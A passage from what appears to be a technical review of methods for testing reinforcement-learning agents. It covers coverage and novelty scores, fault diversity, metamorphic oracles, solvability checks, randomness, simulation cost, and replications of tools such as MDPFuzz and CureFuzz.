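The density is computed from pairs of consecutive states, although Pang and colleagues describe it as a measure of whole sequences. The corridor robot's route 1-2-3-2-1 already includes the moves 2-3 and 3-2, so the failing sequence 3-2-3 contains no new move that would lower its density. The score is closer to a graded form of transition coverage than to coverage of longer sequences.

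The density also depends heavily on the number of steps, because the factors multiply. Leaving aside the term for the first state, factors of 0.9 over 100 steps give a density of about 0.00003, and factors of 1.1 give about 13,800. A density of 0.01 over 100 steps corresponds to an average factor of 0.955, and a density of 1 to an average factor of 1, so raising the threshold a hundredfold raises the required average by less than 5%. This may be why Mazouni found no substantial difference between thresholds of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

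Pang and colleagues consider it an advantage that a tester can lengthen the runs during a campaign. With a fixed threshold, however, longer runs count as new more easily. If every factor in the density is 0.97, a run of 100 steps has a density of 0.048 and counts as familiar, while 200 steps of the same kind of driving have a density of 0.002 and count as new.

Changing the units has an even larger effect, although the agent's behaviour stays the same. A density is an amount per unit, so if a state contains one distance and the tester switches from metres to centimetres, the density of a single state falls by a factor of 100. Each state in a run contributes this factor, so the density of a run of 100 states falls by a factor of $100^{100}$, or $10^{200}$. With two distances in each state, it falls by a factor of $10^{400}$. Standard computer arithmetic cannot represent most numbers below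 about $10^{-308}$, so the result would be stored as zero.

Deterministic tasks make the factors larger instead. If neither the policy nor the simulator involves chance and the recorded state is complete, the present state determines the next one. The true density of the next state is then an infinitely high spike, so the factors grow as the mixtures fit the data more closely.

These effects are consistent with Mazouni's observation that most densities were close to zero or infinite in a new implementation that followed the published formula. The threshold then separates two extremes, and which one a run falls into can depend on its length, the units and the fit of the mixtures as well as its novelty.

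The original code used a different formula, as Mazouni discovered. It capped each factor at 1:

$$p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{M-2}\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(s_t,s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}\right).$$

Mazouni suggests that Pang and colleagues treated densities as probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. A density can be larger; that of a single Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 is about 4 at its centre. The cap changes which runs count as new. A run with 50 factors of 1.1 and 50 of 0.9 has a density of about 0.6 without the cap, which makes it familiar, and about 0.005 with it, which makes it new. With the cap, familiar stretches cannot make up for unfamiliar ones, which is arguably an improvement. But each further step can lower the density but not raise it, so long runs are more likely to count as new.

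Mazouni also found that the original code updated the mixture for single states with only the first state of each run, and the mixture for pairs with a tenth of the states. Pang and colleagues explained this as a compromise between speed and accuracy, and added that the mixtures are not powerful enough for long sequences. However, the shortcut could undermine the score. If a car starts every run at a standstill, the single-state mixture is never updated with states at 15 metres per second. Its density for those states is close to zero, and dividing by it gives a huge factor, which the cap reduces to 1. Many later steps might then have no influence on the score.

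A tester could avoid much of this by averaging the logarithms of the factors over the run and keeping, say, the least familiar 5% of runs. A change of units would shift every run's average by the same amount, so the ranking would stay the same. In Mazouni's replication, the density did not help find more faults, but the replication tested the published formula, not this version.

### Curiosity as prediction error

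CureFuzz, the tool that He, Yang and colleagues (2024) present in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, replaces the density with the error of a small neural network. The idea comes from a method that encourages agents to explore during training, and it works as follows:

1. Create two networks of the same design, a target and a predictor, and give the target random weights that never change.
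2. For each state $s$ in a run, calculate both outputs, $T(s)$ and $P(s)$, and their squared difference $\lVert T(s)-P(s)\rVert^2$.
3. Train the predictor a little so that its output for $s$ moves closer to the target's.
4. Use the average difference over the run as its novelty score.

The target's outputs serve only as something for the predictor to learn. The predictor learns them best for the kinds of state it has seen often, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar state. CureFuzz keeps a passing run if its score exceeds a threshold or its reward is lower than its parent's. It also prefers seeds with high novelty, low reward or a final state that changes a lot when the starting state changes slightly.

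Because the score is an average and not a product, a longer run isn't automatically more or less novel. But an average can hide a brief event. If 299 states have an error of 0.1 and one has an error of 10, the run scores 0.133, less than a run in which every state has an error of 0.15. The order of the states also has little effect on the score. He and colleagues describe the mechanism as predicting the states that follow, but in their algorithm both networks receive the same single state, so shuffling a run's states would change its score only through small effects of the training along the way.

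He and colleagues compared CureFuzz with MDPFuzz and with G-Model, which generates tests with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. They ran each tool for 12 hours on five agents and repeated the experiment five times. The last column shows CureFuzz without the curiosity score.

| Agent | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
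| Driving, reinforcement learning | 120 | 158 | 295 | 46 |
| Driving, imitation learning | 86 | 113 | 181 | 53 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 183 | 138 | 268 | 46 |
| Three cooperating agents | 52 | 185 | 85 | 29 |
| BipedalWalker | 126 | 281 | 658 | 367 |

(Average number of failures found.)

The comparison with the last column is the most informative because only the curiosity score changes. CureFuzz found between 1.8 and 6.4 times as many failures with the score as without it. Its lead over MDPFuzz is harder to interpret because the tools also select seeds differently and CureFuzz is much faster. On the first driving agent, CureFuzz took 0.008 seconds per test for selecting and scoring, while MDPFuzz took 0.855 seconds. The ranking is also unsettled, since Kang and colleagues obtained a different one in 2026.

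To measure how many of the failures were distinct, He and colleagues also divided the state space into a grid and counted the cells that the failures occupied. On the first driving agent, CureFuzz's failures occupied 10 cells with 5 intervals per dimension, 30 with 10 intervals and 89 with 100. The figures for MDPFuzz were 9, 18 and 30. CureFuzz therefore covered 11% more cells on the coarsest grid and about 200% more on the finest. He and colleagues acknowledge that the number of intervals strongly affects the result and is hard to choose, so they report all three.

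### Stopping familiar runs early

MDPFuzz and CureFuzz score a run only after it has finished. SeqDivFuzz, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to save simulation time by stopping unpromising runs early. According to Mazouni, a model trained before fuzzing estimates at set checkpoints whether the state sequence so far is diverse enough, and the tool aborts the run if it is not. According to Kang and colleagues, this model is a Siamese network, which processes two inputs with the same weights so that their outputs can be compared. It compares the current sequence with a sample of reference sequences, called golden sequences, and a vote determines whether the run continues.

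Stopping runs early can save many simulation steps. If each run has 300 steps and the tool stops 80 of every 100 runs at a checkpoint after step 60, the 100 runs take 10,800 steps instead of 30,000, so the same budget allows almost three times as many starts. But the comparisons also take time, and they slowed the tool considerably in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

Early stopping also assumes that the beginning of a run indicates how the rest will go. In the BipedalWalker tests by Pang and colleagues, the first 20 frames are always flat ground, so all runs start similarly. A robot may walk normally over familiar ground for 250 steps and then fall in a way that no earlier test has shown. If a checkpoint ends that run at step 60, the tester never learns of the failure.

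### Keeping the best test for each behaviour

A search guided by reward or novelty can still return hundreds of nearly identical crashes. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) argue that a tester learns more from a varied set of failures than from the largest number of them. They use quality-diversity search, a family of methods that look for the best solution of each of many kinds. Roboticists have used these methods to find many ways for a robot to leave a maze.

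A widely used version is MAP-Elites, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes as filling a grid, the archive, with the best solution found for each cell. The axes of the grid are features chosen in advance. In policy testing, the policy stays fixed and each solution is an initial state. The steps become:

1. Run the policy from random initial states and place each test in the archive according to how the policy behaved.
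2. Pick a test from the archive and change its initial state slightly.
3. Run the policy and record its behaviour, its total reward and the oracle's verdict.
4. If the cell for that behaviour is empty, keep the test. If it is occupied, keep whichever test earned the lower reward.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then list the failing tests in the archive.

Suppose a walking robot's map has two axes, average speed and average lean, each divided into ten intervals. A slow run with a forward lean earns a reward of 120 and takes an empty cell. A later run in the same cell earns 40 and replaces it. In a third run, the robot leans backwards and earns 200. The robot passes this test easily, but the run stays on the map because no other test is in its cell, and small changes to it may lead to a backward fall. A thousand falls with the same average speed and lean would occupy only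 one cell.

Mazouni and colleagues use reward to measure quality because a pass/fail verdict doesn't show how close a run came to failing. Reward is an imperfect substitute. A robot that falls near the end of the course may have collected a reward of 150, while one that barely moves but stays upright collects 20. If both are in the same cell, the passing test replaces the failing one because its reward is lower, unless the penalty for falling is large enough. A tester who wants to keep every failure should record failures separately. Mazouni and colleagues also consider novelty search, an older method that ignores reward and looks only for new behaviour.

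Unlike a novelty score, the map has a total, so a tester can report that the tests filled 35 of 100 cells. Mazouni and colleagues note that this kind of diversity can be seen as a coverage measure. Each cell stands for a kind of run instead of a single state. Like a grid of states, the map may include impossible cells, but it has 100 cells instead of $10^{24}$.

However, someone has to choose the map's axes. If the robot's map records speed and lean but not which foot slipped, falls caused by the left and right feet can compete for the same cell. Choosing good axes takes knowledge of the task. He et al. left a similar tool, DeepHyperion, out of their comparison because they had neither suitable features for their environments nor the expertise to design them.

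Mazouni and colleagues compared two quality-diversity methods with MDPFuzz on three tasks and report that the quality-diversity methods found more diverse faults without a larger test budget. A map-based search has an advantage if diversity is measured on the same map, so the choice of axes also affects the evaluation. *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, a later journal article by Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, extends the approach to runs that involve chance. It uses the variation between repeated runs to define a general behaviour space that needs no knowledge of the task, and reports greater fault diversity without a significant drop in the number of faults found.

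An archive of this kind is specific to one policy, because a retrained agent may behave differently from the same initial states. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses several policies to select the tests. Its method searches for situations that are difficult but confirmed to be solvable, and keeps them varied with archives inspired by quality-diversity search.

### Diversity of inputs, trajectories and failures

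A set of failing tests can be diverse in three respects. The inputs may differ, such as the positions of other cars at the start. The trajectories may differ, which means that the agent behaves differently during the run. Or the failures may have different causes, which is what a developer most wants to know. Consider three sets of ten crashes by a driving agent:

| Set | Inputs | Trajectories | Causes |
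|---|---|---|---|
| The car brakes too late behind a stationary lorry, in ten different towns | varied | similar | one |
| The start shifts by a few centimetres each time, the car takes different turns, and it always fails to give way to traffic from the right | similar | varied | one |
| The car hits the same wall from almost the same start, half the time because it misjudges the distance and half because it reacts too slowly | similar | similar | two |

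Measuring only the inputs would rank the first set highest, and measuring only the trajectories would rank the second highest. Both measures would rank the third set last, although it is the only one with two causes. The third set is adapted from an example by Kang and colleagues, who point out that two crashes into the same obstacle can result from different flaws.

In their experiments on BipedalWalker, the tool whose crashes came from more varied inputs produced less varied trajectories. They clustered the crashes' inputs and trajectories separately and counted the clusters. SeqDivFuzz's crashes formed 8.0 clusters of inputs on average but only 2.0 of trajectories, so the robot fell in similar ways on varied ground. Crashes found by the quality-diversity tool by Mazouni and colleagues formed 2.0 clusters of inputs and 16.4 of trajectories, which means the robot fell in many different ways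 on similar ground.

These counts need some caution. Kang and colleagues chose the number of clusters with the silhouette coefficient, which measures how well separated clusters are. It is not defined for a single cluster, so the lowest possible count is two, which may only mean that the crashes had no clear groups. SeqDivFuzz's count of 8.0 also varied widely between repetitions (standard deviation about 6). Random testing reached 15.8 clusters of trajectories, almost as many as the quality-diversity search.

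Even for a single kind of diversity, the number of groups and their spread can rank two methods differently. In He and colleagues' task with three cooperating agents, G-Model's 185 crashes occupied about 185 cells of the finest grid and CureFuzz's 85 occupied about 85, so by that count G-Model's crashes were more than twice as diverse. But most of G-Model's crashes happened near the edge of the area, while CureFuzz's were spread more widely. On the 10-interval grid, G-Model's tests covered less than a tenth as many cells as CureFuzz's.

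No tool in these studies measures the diversity of causes directly. Kang and colleagues examined four of the BipedalWalker crashes to see whether clusters of trajectories could serve as a proxy for this diversity. In two crashes from one cluster, the robot lost its footing at low speed and fell forwards. In two from another, it tipped back, failed to recover and fell backwards. This gives some support for using trajectory clusters as a proxy, but four crashes are very few, and one fault in how the policy keeps its balance could cause falls in both directions.

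In ordinary software, a tester can check whether two failures share a cause by fixing one defect and rerunning both tests. This check is less reliable for a neural policy because retraining changes many weights at once, so both failures may disappear even if they had different causes.

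## Difficulties of testing agents in changing environments

A tester calculates coverage, novelty and diversity from finished runs, but runs worth measuring are hard to produce with an agent. The tester has to judge a whole run instead of a single answer, usually controls only how the run begins, and may get a different run from the same start.

### Odd actions and real failures

Agents often correct their own mistakes. Pang and colleagues showed this with a driving agent in the CARLA simulator. Two seconds into a run, they forced the steering from almost straight (0.02) to a clear right turn (0.5), and within a few frames the agent steered back to normal. An oracle that checks every action for consistency would have reported an error.

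In their 1,000 runs with extreme steering in random frames, collisions increased only slowly with the share of frames altered.

| Frames with forced steering | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 11.5% |

By comparison, MDPFuzz caused 164 collisions in 3,587 tests (4.6%) just by changing how the runs started.

The experiment may overstate how well a car tolerates forced steering. If left and right were equally likely, 50 forced frames would contain on average about six more steers one way than the other, so most would cancel out. The runs also stop after ten seconds, so a car heading for a wall at that moment counts as safe.

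An oracle that fails a run only when the agent collides or falls avoids false alarms, but it passes a car that misses a cyclist by five centimetres. A tester can catch such cases by also recording how close each run came to a collision.

### Judging a run by comparing it with another

Some tasks have no obvious bad outcome to check for. Metamorphic testing gets around this by running a program on two related inputs and checking whether the outputs are related as they should be. For example, a program that calculates the straight-line distance between two towns should give the same answer when the tester swaps the towns, even if the tester doesn't know the distance. Such a rule is a metamorphic relation, and for a program $f$ it has the form

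$$R_i(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1), f(x_2)),$$

where $R_i$ relates the inputs and $R_o$ the outputs.

In *MDPMORPH* (2025), Li, Zheng and colleagues define nine relations for agents, which fall into five groups:

- After a slight change to the start, the agent's first action should be nearly the same, or exactly the same if it chooses from a fixed list of actions.
- After a slight change to the start, the last states of the run should be nearly the same.
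- From the same start, a longer run should collect clearly more reward than a shorter one.
- Two runs from the same start should have nearly the same sequence of states.
- Two runs from the same start should have nearly the same sequence of rewards.

The first two groups contain three relations each, because the slight change can be random noise, a constant shift or a rescaling.

The relations assume that small changes in a state or action have limited effects on the next state and the reward, and that noise in the environment is the only source of randomness. They also assume that the agent has no memory and always chooses the same action in the same state, which excludes recurrent policies.

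Each environment needs its own numerical threshold for what counts as "nearly the same". Li and colleagues set these thresholds by running the trained agent on 4,000 test cases, raising a threshold whenever the agent violated the relation and otherwise lowering it slightly. This treats the current agent as correct, so testers can use the thresholds only to detect whether a later version behaves differently. Their BipedalWalker agent completed 90% of its tasks but violated none of the relations, so the method could not reveal the faults that made it fail the other 10%.

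To evaluate the relations, they deliberately damaged copies of three agents, for example by shuffling weights or disabling a layer. On average, a relation detected 73% of the damaged agents in Cart-Pole, 93% in Lunar Lander (where a spacecraft has to land safely) and 87% in BipedalWalker. Every damaged agent violated at least one relation. However, most of the damage was severe. The median damaged agent completed none of its tasks in Cart-Pole and BipedalWalker, and 53% in Lunar Lander, so checking only whether the agent completed its task would have exposed most of the damaged agents. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the relations detect subtle faults.

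A metamorphic oracle can also miss failures and flag safe runs. If the relation requires similar final states from neighbouring starts, a car that hits the same wall from both starts satisfies it. A car might also pass an obstacle on the left from one start and on the right from another a few centimetres away. Both runs are safe, but they could end in different lanes and violate the relation.

Eniser and colleagues avoid thresholds with a relation that counts a failure when an agent passes a test but fails an easier version of it. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) applied this relation to Cart-Pole in *Gimitest*, a paper on a testing tool of the same name. They made tests easier by starting the pole closer to upright, and found more than 100 such failures. The agent's success on the harder test is also evidence that the easier one is solvable. But the tester has to know which version is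 easier, and it is not always the one closer to upright. If the pole is already swinging quickly to the right, starting with a slight lean to the left leaves more room for correction than starting upright.

### Situations that arise in the middle of a run

Inserting a sudden obstacle in the middle of a run to test how a car reacts would break the continuity between states. Li and colleagues therefore change only the start of a run, as Pang and colleagues do. In CARLA, Pang and colleagues vary the positions and angles of all 100 vehicles, and the simulator rejects impossible arrangements. For aircraft, they limit the speed to 1,100 feet per second.

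This keeps the runs coherent but puts some later situations out of reach:

- Some events do not follow from the starting state, such as a sensor that fails after 30 seconds.
- The agent may never steer itself into certain states. If a human driver hands over control during a skid, the agent faces a situation that its own driving might never produce.
- Some situations take longer to develop than the run lasts. A ten-second run cannot show a traffic jam building up over ten minutes.

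Even when some starting state leads to the desired situation, the tester may be unable to find that state, because small differences at the start can grow or disappear over hundreds of steps.

One solution is to include later events in the initial configuration. In BipedalWalker, the tester lays out the ground before the first step, so an obstacle that the robot reaches at step 250 doesn't interrupt the run. A driving test could similarly schedule a pedestrian to cross after eight seconds. This works only for events that the tester thinks of, and each event adds to the number of inputs to search. Another option is to let a second agent control part of the environment during the run. Gross and colleagues describe DeepCollision, a tool that trains such an agent to provoke failures. For the result to be realistic, the second agent has to obey the same physical limits as everything else, so it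 may make the car ahead brake but can't make it vanish.

The tester can also start the run in a later situation. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* does this for video games by altering any part of the game's state within valid bounds. The resulting values may each be valid but form a combination that could never occur in play. If the policy is recurrent, the tester must also supply a hidden state that fits the situation. Otherwise a driving agent, for example, might start in the middle of traffic with no record of what came before, and may fail for that reason alone.

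### Tests that no policy could pass

Fuzzing can produce many failures that no policy could have avoided, because a search for low reward tends to select impossible tests, which often earn little reward.

In a simple task, the tester can use rules to prevent tests that no agent could pass. Pang and colleagues place a flat stretch between any two hurdles in BipedalWalker so that an optimal robot could get past both. Such rules are much harder to write for the CARLA tests of Kang and colleagues, in which 66 numbers describe the route, the weather and the other vehicles. Kang and colleagues instead rerun every failed test with a second, independently trained policy and count the failure only if this policy succeeds. They chose their most robust policies for this, which failed in none of 1,000 random tests for Mountain Car and BipedalWalker and in 2.5% for CARLA.

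The check discards every solvable test that both policies fail. Suppose a tool finds 100 failures, ten unavoidable and 90 solvable. If the second policy also fails 20 of the solvable tests, the tester reports 70 failures and misses 20 real ones. These may be the most valuable, since a situation in which two good policies fail could easily make a third fail too. The loss is probably larger than the 0% to 2.5% failure rates suggest, because those rates come from random tests, while a fuzzer looks for difficult ones. Policies trained on similar data may also fail in the same situations.

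The check can also make a failure look avoidable when it wasn't. If the second policy receives information that the first does not, such as the exact position of a hidden pedestrian, its success doesn't show that the first policy could have reacted in time.

Running each test with more policies leaves fewer solvable tests unconfirmed, because one success is enough to show that a test is solvable. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* ran other strong policies on tests that MDPFuzz had recorded as failures in small versions of Atari games. These policies solved about 90% of the tests in Seaquest but only about 40% in Space Invaders. The researchers suspect that many of the unsolved tests are impossible. If all of them are, the total number of failures recorded in Space Invaders is about two and a half times the number that were solvable. A search that solves the task itself, like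 the one by Tappler and colleagues, can confirm that a test is solvable even when every available policy fails it, but only in tasks simple enough to search.

### One test, many trajectories

The same test can produce different trajectories if the policy chooses partly at random or the environment includes chance events. Coverage is then a random quantity too. If $p_c$ is the probability that a test visits cell $c$ in one run, the expected number of cells visited after $n$ runs is

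$$\sum_c \left(1-(1-p_c)^n\right).$$

Suppose a test visits one cell in every run, a second in 20% of runs and a third in 5%. On average, one run covers 1.25 of the three cells, or 42%, while ten runs cover 76% and 59 runs cover 98%. Only the number of runs differs, so a coverage figure is incomplete without the number of runs per test. A comparison of two test sets is fair only if both repeat their tests equally often.

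Rare failures require just as much repetition. To see a failure with probability $p$ per run at least once with 95% probability, a tester needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

runs. That is 59 runs for a 5% chance and 299 for a 1% chance.

Fixing the random seed, the number from which a simulator generates its chance events, makes a test repeatable. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* defines a test as a starting state and a seed, and makes each policy always choose its most likely action. A given policy then produces one trajectory per test, which helps a developer reproduce and examine a failure. But fixing the seed hides the outcomes that other seeds would produce. If a failure occurs for 5% of seeds, a tester who picks one seed at random has a 95% chance of missing it, however often the test runs. Always choosing the most likely action also hides outcomes if the agent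 will choose partly at random in actual use.

A tester can keep both advantages by running each starting state with several seeds, reporting the share of runs that fail, and saving the seeds of those runs. But a saved seed may not recreate the same conditions for a retrained agent. If the simulator draws its random numbers one after another, a change in the agent's behaviour can change which event gets which number, so the new agent may meet different traffic.

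The search for tests is also random. When Kang and colleagues repeated their CARLA experiments five times, the standard deviation of the number of failures was more than 40% of the mean for four of the five guided tools, compared with 4.5% for random testing. A single campaign is therefore weak evidence that one guided tool is better than another.

### Tests that outlast one policy

Retraining changes how an agent acts and therefore which states the same tests reach. A driving agent that used to stay behind slow lorries may learn to overtake, and the old starting positions then lead to states on the other side of the road that no earlier run covered. The tester has to measure coverage again after every change to the policy.

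Retraining can introduce new failures even when the changes to the agent are small. Kang and colleagues retrained their BipedalWalker agent at a very small learning rate on failures that MDPFuzz had found. The agent's failure rate on 1,000 random tests fell from 1.6% to 1.3%, but about nine of the 13 failures (0.9% of tests) were regression faults, meaning that the earlier version had passed those tests. When they used failures from random testing instead, the failure rate rose to 2.6%.

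Developers who train many versions of an agent would benefit from tests that remain useful for all of them. Multi-Policy Test Case Selection, the method in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, chooses such tests from the output of any testing tool:

1. Run $m$ different policies on a candidate test.
2. If no policy passes, give the test a difficulty score of 0. Otherwise, the score is the share of policies that fail.
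3. Place the test on a two-dimensional map. One axis measures how much the policies' observations differ, and the other how uncertain the policies are about their actions.
4. Keep the test if it is harder than the one already in its cell.

With five policies, a test scores 0.8 if four of them fail it and 0 if all five do. The method therefore makes the same mistake as the check by Kang and colleagues, but makes it less often as the number of policies grows.

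The researchers trained more than 100 policies for each of four small Atari games. They used 15 policies to select tests, then ran the tests on 20 others of similar strength. A policy failed a test if the game ended within ten steps. The 20 policies failed these tests more often than tests selected because a single policy had failed them, and the table shows by how much.

| Game | Tests from a genetic search | Tests from MDPFuzz |
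|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 23 points | 5 points |
| Breakout | 15 points | 17 points |
| Seaquest | 14 points | 10 points |
| Space Invaders | 6 points | 6 points |

(Approximate increase in failure rate, in percentage points.)

The gain was small in Space Invaders because about 88% of the other policies already failed the tests that one policy failed. The genetic search used the difficulty score to create its tests, while the method only filtered the failures from MDPFuzz.

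In three of the four games, using the map produced more varied tests than keeping the 2,500 hardest ones. The number of different states per test rose from about 2 to 31 in Space Invaders and by roughly half in Asterix and Seaquest, but fell slightly in Breakout. Without the map, selection could also favour weaknesses that most policies share but one does not. In Asterix, for example, a single policy accounted for 91% of all passes on the 2,500 hardest tests.

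These results show that tests can transfer between policies trained with the same algorithm and script, but not whether the tests would suit an agent trained in another way. The ten-step limit also excludes mistakes whose consequences take longer to appear. More fundamentally, a test that all 15 policies pass scores 0, even if it would expose a fault that only the next version has. A reusable test set can reveal common weaknesses early, but a tester still needs to search for failures specific to the final policy.

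### Several agents acting at once

With several agents, the number of situations multiplies again. In a warehouse with 100 squares, one robot can be in 100 positions, but three robots can be arranged on different squares in 970,200 ways. If each robot has five possible actions, there are 125 joint actions at every step. If the robots are interchangeable, the tester can ignore which robot is on which square, which leaves 161,700 arrangements.

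According to Kang and colleagues, MASTest, a framework by Ma and colleagues, uses a grid to simplify the states of multi-agent systems and compare the agents' behaviour, with the aim of making tests more diverse. Like any grid, it can merge situations that differ in important ways, such as two robots that are about to collide and two that have just avoided each other.

When two agents play each other, it is also harder to tell which one is at fault. Gross and colleagues tested two trained agents in Connect Four, where players take turns dropping discs into seven columns. The second player won every time after four of the seven possible opening moves and lost after the other three. One of those four openings was the middle column, from which the first player can guarantee a win with perfect play. The first player must therefore have made a mistake in that game, and the result is little evidence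 of the second player's strength. A test result for one agent may no longer hold once a developer retrains the other.

### The cost of simulation

Repeated runs, second policies and large sets of tests all take simulation time. In 12 hours of random testing, Kang and colleagues ran about 627,000 tests of Mountain Car, or one every 0.07 seconds, but only 2,377 in CARLA, or one every 18 seconds. At the CARLA rate, a tester who repeated each test 59 times could run about 40 different tests in 12 hours, or fewer than three if each repetition were also run on 15 policies.

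Running time affects which experiments researchers carry out. Kang and colleagues tested retraining only on BipedalWalker, because the same experiment in CARLA would have taken more than a month. Li and colleagues needed about two minutes to run and evaluate all nine relations on a set of 100 test cases in Cart-Pole, and nine hours in BipedalWalker. Much of the evidence therefore comes from small tasks, where the difficulties are mildest.

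A tester can save time by running every test once and repeating only those that came close to failure, but this will miss failures that give no warning in an ordinary run. To find those, the tester also has to repeat some tests that appear safe.

### What Gimitest lets a tester control and record

Most simulators for reinforcement learning have a reset function, which starts an episode, and a step function, which carries out an action. The testing tool Gimitest lets testers run their own code before and after each of these functions. At a reset, the tester can set the starting state or change physical properties such as gravity or the length of Cart-Pole's pole. At each step, the tester can alter the environment or what the agent observes, for example by adding noise to a spacecraft's altitude reading, and check whether the run has failed. Gimitest works with a single agent or with several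 that act in turn or simultaneously.

Its logger can record the state, action, next state and reward at every step, as well as whether the episode has ended and which agent acted. A tester can use these records to calculate state, transition or sequence coverage and to try different grids without running the agent again. For a recurrent policy, the tester would also have to log the hidden state.

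In one demonstration, Gross and colleagues kept the terrain in Lunar Lander fixed and varied only the initial horizontal and vertical force on the spacecraft. With just two inputs, they could plot every test on a map. Random testing showed that the agent was especially unsafe when the force pushed it down and to the right. An evolutionary search and a version of MDPFuzz without coverage guidance found failures in particular clusters. Where an agent appears weak can therefore depend on how the tester searches for failures.

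Gimitest allows changes at any step, so the tester is responsible for keeping them realistic. The tool cannot yet run tests in parallel, and Gross and colleagues have not studied its use with separate simulators such as CARLA, where each test takes longest.

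## Whether higher coverage finds more faults

A coverage-guided tool keeps a test because it reached something new. For this rule to find more faults than the same effort without it, four premises have to hold:

1. The measure separates right behaviour from wrong. If a safe run and a crash can count as the same item, covering the item is no sign that the tests would have caught the crash.
2. Higher coverage reflects more kinds of behaviour, and not just more tests.
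3. Failures lie in places that ordinary tests rarely visit.
4. Measuring coverage costs less than it gains, because the tester could spend the same time on running more tests.

An ablation tests all four together by removing one component from a tool and repeating the experiment. If the tool then finds fewer failures, this suggests that the component was useful.

### MDPFuzz with and without coverage guidance

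MDPFuzz keeps a passing test if its reward is lower than its parent's or if the density of its trajectory is low. Pang and colleagues compared it with a version that uses only the reward. Both versions started from the same seeds and had 12 hours to run, and the full version found more failures. In ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, the two versions found similar numbers of failures in the first four hours. The reward-only version then ran out of seeds and stopped, while the full version found 37 more failures in the remaining eight hours.

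This result shows that the search needed more seeds, but not that the seeds had to be of a new kind. A tool that kept a random tenth of passing tests might also have continued to find failures. The ablation didn't test such a version, and the original evaluation had no random-testing baseline.

In the replication study, Mazouni first examined the published code and found several errors:

- In the task with three cooperating agents, the pool stored references to the starting states instead of copies. The simulation changed these states as it ran, so the pool filled up with final states, and tests made from them were likely to be very short.
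- In the same task, the tool created slightly shifted starts to measure how sensitive the agent was, but never ran the agent from them.
- In BipedalWalker, about 20% of the changes left the test exactly as it was.
- The version without coverage existed only for BipedalWalker. Even there, it still calculated the density and then ignored it, which slowed it down for no benefit.

Mazouni repaired the code, added the missing versions and ran each one three times on the four original tasks. The version without coverage found more failures on three tasks, and the density helped only in the driving simulator CARLA. When Mazouni left the errors with the cooperating agents unfixed, the original result reappeared, which suggests that the errors were already there when Pang and colleagues ran their evaluation.

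Speed explains part of the difference. Outside CARLA, the version without coverage usually ran the same number of tests in less than half the time. Mazouni therefore also wrote a new implementation from the published algorithm and gave every method 5,000 tests, however long they took. This experiment had seven tasks. The three new ones were Cart-Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi, in which an agent collects and delivers passengers on a grid. Each method ran with five random seeds, or three in CARLA.

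With equal numbers of tests, the version without coverage found 175% more failures than MDPFuzz in ACAS Xu and 33% more in CARLA, and it never found fewer. Both versions beat random testing in six of the seven tasks, so the parts of the tool other than coverage are useful. Mazouni also tried 20 combinations of settings for the density and found none that justified using it.

The change in CARLA is puzzling because the density had helped there in the repaired original code. The capped formula in that code may guide testing better than the published one. The change may also be due to chance, because Mazouni ran each version only three times, and Kang and colleagues later saw failure counts in CARLA vary widely between repetitions.

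The replication is strong evidence against this density, but Mazouni calls for further research before extending the conclusion to coverage guidance in general. CureFuzz's curiosity score did much better in an ablation, although the tool's own developers made that comparison.

### When one item contains both safe and unsafe behaviour

If 2% of the runs that pass through a cell end in a crash, the first visit covers the cell but has a 98% chance of missing the crash. Further visits add no coverage, so a coverage-guided search does not favor them. For ordinary software, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) proposed probabilistic coupling, a method that assesses how well a set of test goals represents a given fault. It also estimates the probability that tests meeting all the goals will detect the fault.

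Some evidence supports the first premise. Pang and colleagues recorded which neurons were active in the agents they tested and plotted the patterns with t-SNE. Runs that ended in a crash were clearly separate from normal ones in the plot. A detector based on the distance to known clusters scored above 0.78 for every agent, where guessing would score 0.5.

However, the detector had learned from about 2,400 abnormal examples. A coverage-guided search has no such examples, so it treats every unfamiliar pattern as equally promising, whether it comes from a crash or from a safe manoeuvre that the agent rarely performs. The patterns may also differ partly because a car about to hit a wall is in an unusual position, whatever led it there.

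*Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues, 2020), the earliest study of coverage in reinforcement learning, compared neuron coverage with reward for two networks that had learned to play Mountain Car. It did not measure faults, though it is often taken as evidence against the premise that higher coverage finds more of them. The first network activated 95% of its neurons on average during training and the second 86%, but the first reached the goal in only 42% of test episodes and the second in 77%. The correlation between coverage and reward was −0.06 for the first network and −0.56 for the second.

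Trujillo and colleagues conclude that good neuron coverage does not necessarily mean success at the task. But a tester looks for runs in which the agent does badly. If runs with higher coverage earn less reward, as the correlation of −0.56 suggests, coverage might even help to find failures. The study can't show whether it does, because it didn't count the failures found by different test sets, and it examined only two networks on one simple task.

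### More kinds of behaviour, or only more tests

Adding a test can raise coverage but never lower it, as long as the list of items to cover stays fixed. Larger test sets therefore tend to have higher coverage, and they also tend to find more faults because they contain more tests. To find out whether coverage itself helps find faults, a researcher has to compare test sets of the same size.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew random subsets of the developers' tests, 1,000 for each size (3 tests, 10, 30, 100 and so on), for a total of 31,000 subsets. They measured each subset's effectiveness with mutation testing, which plants small defects in copies of a program, for example by changing a constant or reversing a condition. Each altered copy is a mutant, and a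 subset "kills" a mutant if at least one of its tests fails on it.

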